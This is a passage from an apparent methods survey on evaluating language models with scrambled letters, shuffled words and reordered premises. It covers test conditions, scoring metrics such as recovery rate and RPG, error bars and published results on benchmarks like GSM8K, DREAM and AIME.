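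Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled training text had kept some information about order. The program shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in order. In short sentences, some words also kept their original neighbours by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues used the shuffle-trained model's internal representations to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, and were right 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for the normally trained model and close to 50% for a model with no information about position.

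They also found that shuffled training did more damage on some other tasks. One uses sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the reader has to decide who "he" is. Without the word order, the reader can't tell who explained the theory to whom, just as a reader of the shuffled kiwi problem can't tell which number was Friday's. The shuffle-trained model scored 8.1 points lower on average than the normal one on the group of tasks that included this one.

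*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes a program that tries to put shuffled words back in order. It starts from a random order, cuts the sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping a new order whenever GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, rates it as more probable. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 77 at five to nine words to 31 at 40 to 49 words. Human raters compared 250 of the restored sentences with the originals and judged 47 to be identical. Among sentences shorter than 20 words, they judged more than half to have the same or a similar meaning.

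This program looks for the most probable sentence, which isn't always the original. It rearranged a sentence in which an essay by Mao Zedong developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin into one in which Marx and Lenin developed a thesis of Mao's. The new sentence is fluent and uses all the same words, but it reverses the history. A better language model might avoid this mistake if its training data covered Marx and Mao well enough. Training wouldn't help it recover how many kiwis Oliver picked on Friday, unless the training data included that problem.

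### Shuffled facts in large models

Mehrafarin and colleagues' test shows how shuffling can break up a sentence but leave the answer recognizable. Besides the questions on which accuracy barely changed, they used a set called Bamboogle, whose answers are nearly all names, dates or numbers. A model can answer a question that starts with "When" by finding a date in the shuffled facts, without working out how the facts fit together.

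To remove this shortcut, the researchers jumbled the letters of names and replaced dates with nonsense words. The table shows how much the models' answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and version | Facts in order | Facts shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2-13B, original names and dates | 74 | 63 |
| LLaMA 2-13B, gibberish | 49 | 10 |
| Flan-T5, original names and dates | 96 | 77 |
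| Flan-T5, gibberish | 97 | 59 |

Shuffling did far more harm once the answers no longer looked like names or dates. When Mehrafarin and colleagues asked the models to restore the order of shuffled facts, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Flan-T5 only 21%, so the models are unlikely to have been rebuilding the sentences internally. They might have recovered part of the order without being able to write out the whole sentence, but a simpler explanation is that they spotted a name or date. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so we can infer little about newer ones from these restoration rates.

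### Reordered sentences in large models

Reordering whole sentences does less damage, but it can still change the answer if the sentences describe a series of events. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) took GSM8K problems with at least five sentences, left the final question in place and reordered the rest. They then went through the problems by hand, editing the wording where necessary and checking that the answer stayed the same. The resulting benchmark, R-GSM, has 220 pairs of problems.

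| Model | Original order | Reordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. He ends up with 240 of them. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last but still says he lost them "while getting home". All four models solved the original and failed on this version. The printed response subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290. Mistakes about the order of events made up 45% of GPT-4-turbo's errors on reordered problems whose originals it had solved.

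The drops in the table probably overstate the effect of an average reordering, because Chen and colleagues ran a program that tried different orders until a model failed. They kept the failing order if it left the correct answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in logic puzzles made of invented words, with rules such as "If fum, then wozz". With 12 rules in the order of the proof, GPT-4-turbo gave a fully valid proof 96.5% of the time. With the rules in other orders, it did so 76% to 84.5% of the time. They had generated these puzzles themselves, so the model can hardly have scored higher by recalling them. A model can do worse on reordered text simply because the new order makes the reasoning harder to follow.

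If that is right, a better order should raise scores. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o list each problem's conditions in the order the worked solution used them, then rewrite the problem in that order or in reverse. They tested models from GPT-3.5-turbo to DeepSeek-R1 on rewritten problems from GSM8K, AIME and MATH, a set of competition problems. The solution order generally raised accuracy, although DeepSeek-R1 gained little when they counted only problems it solved in most of its attempts. The reverse order usually lowered accuracy slightly, but GPT-4o did marginally better with it on AIME.

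The rewriting may have made some problems clearer, but that alone wouldn't explain why the two orders gave different results. The solution order also reveals part of the solution, because a model that takes the conditions one by one is already following it. The original order of a benchmark problem therefore affects its difficulty, and reordering the sentences could make the problem easier if its conditions were presented awkwardly.

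### Shuffled reasoning that still contains the answer

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, reported what looks like much greater tolerance for shuffling. They shuffled a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, and left the question intact. Three models wrote ten chains for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Each model then received the question with its own chain, in order or shuffled, followed by "Thus, the answer is" to make it answer at once.

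| Model | Chain in order | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% | 0% |

But a word shuffle removes no words, so the chains still contained the final answer whenever the model had written it. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, the answer, 70, appears seven times in the chain. A model that receives these words in any order only has to pick out the right number, not solve the problem again.

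Chen and colleagues measured part of this effect with GPT-OSS-120B. When they masked every occurrence of the correct answer but left the chain in order, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it to 71.3%. The model may have needed little work to get the remaining answers right, because a line such as "21+49" survives both changes and leaves only the last sum to do. Chen and colleagues didn't combine a word shuffle with a masked answer, which would show how much the scores in the table depend on a visible answer.

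Picking out the answer isn't trivial, however. Shuffling tokens made accuracy collapse, even though many short numbers probably survived intact. Deleting all the letters from GPT-OSS-120B's chains and then shuffling the rest gave an accuracy of 37.3%, although the answer was still there. Accuracy on word-shuffled chains did not fall when "Thus answer: 123." was added up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, so the model wasn't simply choosing the most frequent candidate.

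The same word shuffle lowered scores much more on programming tasks, where OLMo-3.1-32B fell from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 63.5% to 27.2%. Shuffling leaves an AIME answer intact because it is a single number, but a program's many words and symbols work only in the right order.

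## How to run and score the test

If a model is less accurate on scrambled questions than on the originals, it may have failed to read the scrambled text, or read it and failed to solve the problem. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have guessed it from the answer options. Researchers can narrow down these explanations by running the same items under six conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the score shows |
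| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The published question | How well the model does with nothing scrambled |
| Scrambled | The scrambled question and a request to answer it | Unscrambling and solving combined |
| Random letters | The same text with random letters in place of the real ones | What the model gets right without the words |
| Unscramble only | The scrambled question and a request to restore it | How well the model reads the scrambled text |
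| Unscramble, then answer | A request to restore the question first and then solve it | Whether writing out the restored text helps |
| Options only | The answer options without the question | How far the options give the answer away |

Random letters turn the first sentence of the baker problem into something like "A qumep tozvi 6 hrdaw kepn 12 ouwzt mqca lbe gvrni 50 xo jup dwkae." No solver can recover the words, but the numerals remain in their original order, so a model that multiplies the first two and subtracts the third will still get 22. This control therefore counts lucky guesses from the numbers as well as from the answer options.

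Cao and colleagues used this control on news questions, replacing letters only in the supporting text, so the model could still read the question and the options. The options-only condition removes both the supporting text and the question. It works only for multiple-choice tests, but its prompt looks normal, so it can help explain odd results. If a model does worse with random letters than with the options alone, the gibberish itself is probably lowering its score.

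"Unscramble, then answer" works best as two separate requests, with only the restored text in the second. In a single request, the model can still refer to the scrambled version while solving. Some models also unscramble without being asked. GPT-4 began its answer to one of Cao and colleagues' scrambled algebra problems by writing out the whole question in clean English. On another, about a train, it went straight to the calculation and used the right speeds and times, but it made an arithmetic mistake, got 13.75 hours and chose the option "13.5" (the correct answer is 12.5). This counts as a failure on scrambled text, although the model had evidently deciphered it.

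### What to put in the prompt

Researchers have to decide whether to tell the model how the text was scrambled. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible transformations to AIME problems. They described nearly all of them to the model in plain English and told it to restore the problem before solving it. For a random scramble, researchers can tell the model only that the letters of each word are out of order. Running the test with and without the explanation shows how much of a model's difficulty comes from not knowing how the text was changed.

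Worked examples don't always help a model read scrambled text. Cao and colleagues asked models to restore fully scrambled sentences, with and without three solved examples. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, repaired 37% of the damage with the examples and 19% without them. GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly worse with them (73% instead of 78%), and GPT-4 repaired about 96% either way.

The examples should be the same for the original and scrambled questions, so that only the question changes. In Cao and colleagues' algebra test, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 2.8 points when only the problem was fully scrambled, but by 9.8 points when the examples were fully scrambled too.

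| GPT-4 on AQuA-RAT | Clean examples | Fully scrambled examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original problem | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| Fully scrambled problem | 64.2% | 60.2% |

Testers also choose whether to let the model write a chain of thought. Cao and colleagues' news prompt ends with "the answer is", which pushes the model to choose at once, so it has to do any unscrambling internally. With a chain of thought, the model can restore the text in writing and check it. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different abilities, so comparing two models is unfair if only one writes out its steps.

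Letting the model run code changes the task even more. One line of Python can reverse every word in a question, and a short program can look up anagrams in a word list. The model can also do the arithmetic in code. Researchers studying how models read scrambled text should turn off code execution or report scores with code separately.

### Scoring the restored text

Cao and colleagues score restored text by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Kebar" is four edits away from "baker". If a model restores it as "biker", one edit remains, so the model has repaired three quarters of the damage. The recovery rate applies this idea to the whole test:

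> Recovery rate = (D − R) ÷ D
>
> D = total edit distance between the scrambled texts and the originals
>
> R = total edit distance between the model's restored texts and the originals

Cao and colleagues print the numerator of this fraction as R − D, both in their preprint and in the version published at the EMNLP 2023 conference. A perfect restoration would then score −100%. This must be a misprint, because their results fit D − R. GPT-4's restorations of fully scrambled sentences were 5.47 edits from the originals on average, with a reported recovery rate of 95.94%. GPT-3.5-turbo's figures were 29.80 edits and 77.88%. With the sign corrected, both pairs of figures imply that the scrambled sentences were about 134.7 edits from the originals.

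A model that copies the scrambled text unchanged scores 0%. Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, scored below zero because its output was further from the originals (180.8 edits) than the scrambled sentences were. This can happen when a model invents a sentence or adds comments, so researchers should remove any introduction such as "Here is the restored text" before measuring.

The recovery rate weights every character equally, so it penalizes restoring "Samira" as "Marisa" (three edits) more than restoring "three" as "there" (two edits), even though the first error rarely matters and the second loses a number. Yu and colleagues instead report accuracy, counting only exact matches as correct. This is stricter, but it treats a single wrong name the same as a completely wrong restoration. For word problems, it also helps to check whether the restored text still leads to the right answer.

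### Two ways to compare the answers

Yu and colleagues divide accuracy on the scrambled questions by accuracy on the originals, which gives retained accuracy. Cao and colleagues first subtract the score with random letters from both, and call the result Relative Performance Gain (RPG):

> Retained accuracy = scrambled ÷ original
>
> RPG = (scrambled − random letters) ÷ (original − random letters)

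On the dialogue questions in DREAM, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 92.5% with the original text, 45.6% with fully scrambled text and 26.1% with random letters. Its retained accuracy is 45.6 ÷ 92.5, or 49%. Its RPG is (45.6 − 26.1) ÷ (92.5 − 26.1), or 29%. The table applies the same calculations to three more of Cao and colleagues' results.

| Model and test | Original | Scrambled | Random letters | Retained accuracy | RPG |
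| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, DREAM | 92.5% | 45.6% | 26.1% | 49% | 29% |
| text-davinci-003, DREAM | 92.3% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 57% | 18% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, RealtimeQA | 96.2% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 67% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7b, RealtimeQA | 47.4% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 82% | −7% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite order on both tests. For the Llama models, RPG is the better guide. Llama-2-7b has the highest retained accuracy in the table because most of its score never depended on the text. It did no better with scrambled text than with random letters.

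The DREAM result is harder to interpret. DREAM questions have three options, so guessing should give about 33%, but GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 26.1% with random letters. It may have declined to choose an option when the dialogue was gibberish. If it had guessed as well as text-davinci-003, which scored 43.9%, its RPG would have been 4%, and text-davinci-003 would have scored higher on both measures. A model that refuses to guess can therefore get a higher RPG than one that guesses well. Anyone who reports RPG should also give the three accuracies used to calculate it.

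RPG also becomes unstable when the original and random-letter scores are close. Llama-2-7b's two scores differ by 28 of the 346 news questions, so a single question changes its RPG by almost 4 points.

### Why guessing odds are a poor baseline

The random-letter condition takes extra work, but its score is a better baseline to subtract than the 25% expected from blind guessing with four options. GPT-4 answered 62% of the four-option news questions correctly when the supporting text was random letters. It was unlikely to have seen the news, but general knowledge can make some options much more plausible than others.

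The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 84.7% on the original news texts, 48.0% on the scrambled ones and 44.5% with random letters. It seems to keep 39% of its ability if the baseline is 25%, but it keeps only 9% if the baseline is its own random-letter score.

A model can score above chance even on questions that have no real answer. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA out of random words. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of 5 to 20 words, followed by four options of one to six words each. A random draw decides which option counts as correct. They gave the test to 13 open models, with five worked examples before each question.

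They then moved the correct option to the same position, such as A, in every question and worked example. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, averaged above 95% across the four positions, and a third reached 96.4% in its best run. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations referred to the answers in the examples. Other models seemed to follow the pattern without mentioning it.

This arrangement is much easier to exploit than a normal test, where the correct letter varies. The paper gives conflicting results for when the letter does vary. With the options in their original order, the text reports scores of around 25% for all the models, but the detailed results table lists 34% to 99%. NonsenseQA therefore shows that models can exploit the format, but not how much this raises scores on ordinary benchmarks.

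Nowak and colleagues propose a remedy called Matched-and-Dashed, which replaces the letters A to D with identical dashes and asks the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small text-similarity model then matches that text to the closest option. In the detailed results, the two models that had averaged above 95% still scored 49% and 54% with this remedy, and the other 11 averaged between 27% and 38%. The plain-language summary of *ABCD* gives the stronger impression that the remedy nearly solves the problem, with most of the models that scored 95% falling back to roughly 25%.

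The remedy doesn't correct for a model's preference for options in a certain position, so researchers should also vary where the correct answer appears. If the options themselves are scrambled, a model may still write its choice in clean English, so the similarity model should compare it with the clean options. The new format can also lower scores on the original questions, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B on CommonsenseQA (from 83% to 72%). The original and scrambled questions should therefore use the same format.

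### Answers that are missing or unreadable

A scoring program usually records only right and wrong, but some "wrong" answers aren't answers at all. Each response should go into one of five categories:

| Outcome | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- |
| Right | The final answer matches the answer key |
| Wrong | The model gave a final answer, and it doesn't match |
| Refused | The model declined to answer or said that it couldn't read the text |
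| Cut off | The response reached the token limit before a final answer |
| Unreadable | The response is complete, but the program can't find an answer in it |

Scrambling can make the last three more common without making the problem harder to solve. Golikov and colleagues report that refusals account for most of Claude Opus 4.6's drop in score on the transformed AIME problems. In their chart, they mark lost answers separately but shade refusals and other failed answers the same way, so a reader can't tell how many there were of each.

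Golikov and colleagues limited responses to about 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as failures. Scrambled text uses up such a limit faster, because it splits into more tokens and the model may write out a restored version first. In Yu and colleagues' test, reordering the inner letters of words made GPT-3.5-turbo's prompts 46.5% longer in tokens. Researchers should record how many responses reach the limit in each condition, and rerun those items with a higher limit if they can.

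When a scoring program can't find a model's answer, the program is often at fault. Nowak and colleagues told models to finish with "the answer is" and their choice. Most models did so in over 95% of responses on a large multiple-choice exam, but two DeepSeek models did so in only 73% and 84%, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces. Looser search patterns found nearly all the remaining answers. Some standard scoring programs pick a random option when they can't find an answer. On a four-option test, this hides the failure and marks about a quarter of these cases correct.

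Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 scrambled questions right and 10 wrong, refuses 20, runs out of tokens on 5 and gives unreadable answers to 5. Its accuracy is 60% on all 100 questions and 86% on the 70 with readable answers. The higher figure could be misleading, because the model may have refused the hardest questions. It is better to report both figures, and to compare the 86% with the model's score on the original versions of those 70 questions.

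### How large a fall has to be

Even with perfect records, a small fall in score may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary between such samples. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions.

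GPT-4 fell from 66.9% to 64.2% on AQuA-RAT when the questions were scrambled. The percentages in Cao and colleagues' table fit a set of 254 questions, of which GPT-4 got 170 right in the original form and 163 when scrambled. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of √(3.0² + 3.0²), or about 4.2 points. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) would then run from a fall of 11.0 points to a rise of 5.5, so the fall could be chance. GPT-3.5-turbo's fall on the same test, from 134 correct answers to 76, is far too large to be chance, with an interval of 14 to 31 points.

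But the two scores come from the same questions, so a paired comparison is better. For each question, subtract the scrambled score from the original score. The result, d, is 1 if the model got only the original right, −1 if it got only the scrambled version right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is then:

> √( sum of (d − average d)² ÷ (n(n − 1)) )

Miller gives this formula for comparing two models on the same questions, but it applies equally to one model answering two versions of each question. It usually gives a smaller standard error because a question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other.

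A net loss of seven answers could come about in very different ways:

| Lost through scrambling | Gained | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0 | 1.0 points | 0.7 to 4.8 points |
| 27 | 20 | 2.7 points | −2.5 to 8.0 points |

In the first case the fall is probably real, and in the second it could easily be noise. We can't tell from the published percentages which case is closer to the truth, but GPT-4's other scores suggest a lot of noise. On the unscrambled problems, it scored anywhere from 66.9% to 72.0% depending on how heavily the examples were scrambled. Its best score in the table, 74.0%, came when 20% of the words in both the problem and the examples were scrambled. A fall of 2.8 points is therefore no evidence that scrambling hurt GPT-4 on this test. Researchers should publish the result for every question so that others can run the paired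 comparison.

A single random scramble adds noise, since one version of a word may be much easier to read than another. Making five scrambles of each question reduces this noise, but 254 questions scrambled five ways are not 1,270 independent questions. Miller describes the same problem in MGSM, which repeats each arithmetic question in several languages. Treating the translations as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the repetition gave 1.62. The simplest solution is to average the five scores for each question before calculating d and keep n at 254.

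The same applies to repeated answers to one prompt. Golikov and colleagues collected 8 answers from commercial models and 16 from open ones for each of the 60 problems in two years of AIME. If a model's chances of solving each problem were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in Miller's example, 8 answers to each of 60 problems would give a standard error of about 4.2 points. Treating the answers as 480 separate problems would understate the error as 2.3 points. An unlimited number of answers per problem would only reduce the error to 3.7 points, because the test would still have only 60 problems.

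Researchers sometimes set a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. It changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from question to question, since a model that answered a question correctly 60% of the time may now get it right always or never.

RPG needs a different method because it is a ratio of differences. One option is bootstrapping, which recalculates RPG on a few thousand new sets of questions, each drawn at random from the test questions with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval, which can be very wide for small groups of questions. GPT-4's RPG of 30% on DREAM's arithmetic questions is consistent with a group of just 46, with 35 right in the original form, 21 when scrambled and 15 with random letters. One more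 correct answer on the scrambled questions would raise RPG by 5 points.

When a study tests many models and scramble rates, some differences will look significant by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might have left out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to more than two models with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a single test for any difference among them. The same test could compare one model's scores at several scramble rates.

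It is best to work out how many questions the experiment needs before running it. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the scores were unpaired, meeting that standard for a fall from 66.9% to 64.2% would take about 4,700 questions in each condition. With 254 questions, the fall would have to be about 12 points. Pairing the scores lowers these numbers by an amount that depends on how often the two versions of a question get the same result.

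## What models have scored on scrambled questions

Models' scores on scrambled questions range from zero to nearly the same as on the originals, depending on the model, the task and the kind of scramble. Two of the three main studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact figures no longer describe current models. Their results still show which kinds of question have the largest drops in score and how weak and strong models differ.

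### News questions in 2023

Cao and colleagues scrambled the supporting text of their 346 news questions. The table gives six models' results under RS, which lets every letter in a word move. The last three columns show RPG at three scramble rates. RPG is the share of a model's advantage over random letters that remains after scrambling.

| Model | Original | Fully scrambled | Random letters | RPG at 20% | RPG at 50% | RPG at 100% |
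| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 97.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% | 95% | 87% | 66% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93.9% | 77.5% | 54.9% | 94% | 83% | 58% |
| Llama-2-70b | 88.4% | 67.9% | 57.2% | 93% | 74% | 34% |
| Falcon-180b | 84.7% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 92% | 78% | 28% |
| Flan-UL2 | 98.6% | 49.7% | 46.2% | 95% | 82% | 7% |

GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its advantage when every word was scrambled, answering 323 questions correctly compared with 338 from the clean text. The drop is small but probably not due to chance. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of questions, its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.3 to 7.4 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo did almost as well as GPT-4 on the clean text but answered 53 fewer questions correctly when the text was scrambled.

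Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, beat GPT-4 on the original text, but on fully scrambled text it did little better than on random letters. A model's score on the originals is therefore a poor guide to its score on scrambled versions, at least when most good models get nearly all the originals right.

Larger models usually did better within a family. The basic versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) had RPGs of −7%, 12% and 34%. Falcon-180b scored below the much smaller Llama-2-70b, but Cao and colleagues ran Falcon-180b in a compressed form to save memory, which may have lowered its score.

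Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. Llama-2-70b-chat scored higher than the base Llama-2-70b on the unscrambled text (96.2% against 88.4%) but lower on the scrambled text (64.7% against 67.9%).

The scramble rate had less effect than one might expect until it reached 100%. With half the words scrambled, all six models in the table kept about three quarters or more of their advantage. The clean words around a scrambled one help a model guess it, and they may also make guessing unnecessary. If the answer is "baby formula" and the program leaves those two words unscrambled, a model can match them to the option without reading any scrambled words. Scores at 20% or 50% are therefore only weak evidence that a model can unscramble text.

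### Restoring a text and answering from it

In a separate task, Cao and colleagues asked models to write out the original sentences. The next table shows each model's recovery rate, which is the share of the scrambling it undid. The prompts contained no worked examples, and every word the rule could change was scrambled.

| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | All letters moved |
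| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 70% | 19% |
| Falcon-180b | 83% | 58% | below 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | 42% | below 0 |

The models' scores differed only modestly on the internet meme's version of the scramble (first column), which keeps each word's first and last letters in place. They differed much more when all the letters were moved, and only GPT-4 was almost unaffected. A test that uses the meme's version could therefore make a weak model look much closer to a strong one than it is.

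Llama-2-70b made fully scrambled sentences worse when it tried to restore them, yet it kept a third of its advantage on the news questions. A model can answer without restoring the sentence, because one or two recognisable words may be enough to pick the right option. The instructions may also explain part of the difference, since restoring a sentence is an unusual request that a basic language model may fail to follow even if it can make out some of the words.

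Four of the scrambling rules keep two letters of each word in place. Models generally scored lowest when the two letters were at random positions, higher when one was the last letter, higher still when one was the first, and highest when they were the first and last. The first letter therefore helped more than the last, as it does for human readers. This ranking didn't hold on the news questions, where the differences between the four rules were small enough that chance could have changed the order.

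### Dialogues and algebra

Most models did much worse with scrambled text on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, than on the news questions. When the text was fully scrambled, GPT-3.5-turbo's RPG was 29% on the dialogues and 66% on the news, and text-davinci-003's was 18% and 58%. GPT-4's lead over the other models was wider on the dialogues. Even with 180 billion parameters, an open model showed little improvement.

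One printed item suggests why. A man asks a woman how long she has been teaching at a middle school. She says that she has taught for ten years, is tired of teaching the same textbook (scrambled as "edirt fo higneact het mesa bokoextt") and is considering trying something new. The question asks what she will probably do, and the right answer is "To change her job." The dialogue doesn't contain that phrase, but it does mention a textbook, as do both wrong options, so a model that only matches recognisable words to the options is likely to pick a wrong one. GPT-4 answered correctly. Cao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that DREAM needs better comprehension of longer texts.

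Arithmetic questions suffered more than the other types in DREAM, even for GPT-4, whose RPG on them was only 30% (on perhaps 46 questions). On the algebra problems of AQuA-RAT, however, scrambling barely affected it. These scores are for prompts with four clean worked examples:

| Share of words scrambled in the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% |
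| 20% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 67.7% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 100% | 64.2% | 29.9% | 26.8% |

The problems have five options, so guessing would score 20%. At full scrambling, the two older models lost most of their lead over guessing, while GPT-4's score fell by so little that the drop could be due to chance.

GPT-4 did badly on simple arithmetic questions about dialogues (DREAM) but well on algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), partly because the prompts differed. On AQuA-RAT, GPT-4 could restore the scrambled problem in a chain of thought before solving it. The DREAM prompt, like the one for news questions, required an immediate answer.

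The way numbers are written may also affect scores, since the program scrambled number words but not digits. In the teacher's reply, "ten" became "ent", which could also unscramble to "net". Dialogues often give prices and times in words, while algebra problems mostly use digits. A fall in accuracy on scrambled arithmetic can therefore depend on whether numbers appear as words or digits and whether the model can write out its steps, as well as on the arithmetic itself.

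Cao and colleagues also tested whether the right answer to a DREAM question could be predicted from Llama-2's internal state. They recorded that state after each of the model's layers, its successive stages of processing, and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the answer became easier to predict in the later layers when only some words were scrambled or when the first letters stayed in place. The results for fully scrambled text were more like those for random letters. For example, prediction hardly improved around the 20th layer in either case, though it did for the milder scrambles. This fits Llama-2-70b's failure to restore fully scrambled sentences. We can't tell from this what happened inside GPT-4, whose internal states outsiders cannot inspect.

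### Practice with scrambled text

Cao and colleagues could not say why GPT-4 did so well, but they tested one possible reason: that its training data had contained a lot of misspelled text. They took Llama-2-13b, which was poor at reading scrambled text, and trained it further on articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. They made three versions:

| Version | What they did to the training text |
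| --- | --- |
| Control | Nothing |
| Scrambled | Moved all the letters in some words |
| Typing errors | Swapped two neighbouring letters in some words, never the first letter |

For the last two versions, they altered 30% of the words longer than two letters in 60% of the text samples, so about 18% of such words changed overall. The articles were unrelated to the test questions.

The model trained on scrambled words improved on every task. The control did about as well as the untrained model on most tests, so extra training text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The model trained on scrambled words could also partly restore fully scrambled sentences, and did so better than Falcon-180b, a model almost 14 times its size. Training on typing errors helped less with answering questions, but it made the model much better at restoring words that kept their first letter. When the last letter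 also stayed in place, that model did about as well as the one trained on scrambled words.

The practice text contained ordinary encyclopedia articles, so it would not have taught the model to reason better about dialogues or news. Two models with the same reasoning ability could therefore get very different scores on a scrambled benchmark because one had seen more misspelled text. It is uncertain whether this explains GPT-4's lead, since ordinary web text contains many typing errors but few words with all their letters jumbled. Cao and colleagues suggest that the ability to read scrambled text might instead emerge as models get larger.

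### Letters and words on GSM8K

In 2024, Yu and colleagues extended the tests to shuffled words and sentences. They used five datasets, more than 20 kinds of scramble, and eight models from the GPT, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families. Their results for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, show how much the unit of scrambling matters on the word problems of GSM8K:

| Version of GSM8K | GPT-4o's accuracy | Retained accuracy |
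| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 91.8% | – |
| All letters reordered within words | 82.7% | 90% |
| Words shuffled | 56.3% | 61% |

GPT-4o scored 9 points lower when the letters were reordered and more than 35 points lower when the words were shuffled. Unlike the word shuffle, the letter scramble keeps each number next to what it counts, though to a person it might look just as garbled or worse.

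The two drops in score are also different kinds of evidence. A solver good enough at anagrams could in principle score as well on the letter scramble as on the originals, so the 9 lost points probably reflect a limit of the model. But even the best solver would score lower on the shuffled problems than on the originals if some of them, like the baker problem, no longer have a single answer. We would need to know how many shuffled problems still had one answer to say how far GPT-4o fell short of the best possible score.

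GPT-4o's score on reordered letters may be slightly inflated compared with GPT-4's 2023 scores, because Yu and colleagues seem to have left the shortest words intact. But GSM8K has no answer options, so GPT-4o couldn't pick the closest number from a list.

### Yes/no questions that scrambling did not hurt

Yu and colleagues report that models in the GPT-4 family scored 0.2% to 2.2% higher on scrambled versions of BoolQ than on the original. They call these rises abnormal and suggest that the model's attention to certain displaced words could cause them.

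A simpler explanation for why the score didn't fall is that the printed items scramble only the passage, so a strong model may be able to answer the unscrambled question from what it already knows. The random-letter control from the 2023 study would help to check this. If GPT-4o scored as well with random letters in place of the passage, its score on the scrambled version would be no evidence that it had read the passage.

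Chance alone could explain the rises. Two separate scores of around 90% on a set of 1,000 questions could easily differ by 2.2 points. With eight models and more than 20 scrambles, some models would score higher on some scrambled versions than on the originals even if scrambling had no effect.

Yu and colleagues conclude that scrambling hurts performance more on complex logical tasks, such as mathematics, than on simpler ones. They are probably right, and results on the arithmetic questions in DREAM support this, but comparing GSM8K with BoolQ exaggerates the difference. All the text of a GSM8K item is scrambled, while a BoolQ item keeps its question readable and has only two possible answers. A fairer comparison would scramble the same parts of each item and subtract the model's score without a readable text.

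They also propose scrambling as an easy way to make new tests out of old ones, because models differ in how well they handle scrambled text and the differences match common assessments of their ability. The news questions from 2023 support this to some extent. Flan-UL2 and GPT-4 scored almost the same on the clean version but more than 40 points apart on the scrambled version. GPT-4 was much stronger in general, so the scrambled scores reflected the difference between the two models more accurately. However, the fine-tuning experiment suggests that a little training on scrambled text could move a model up such a ranking without making it better at anything else.

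### Contest problems in 2026

Golikov and colleagues set a much harder test, with AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and models that reason at length before answering. Their 13 transformations fall into four groups:

| Group | What the model sees |
| --- | --- |
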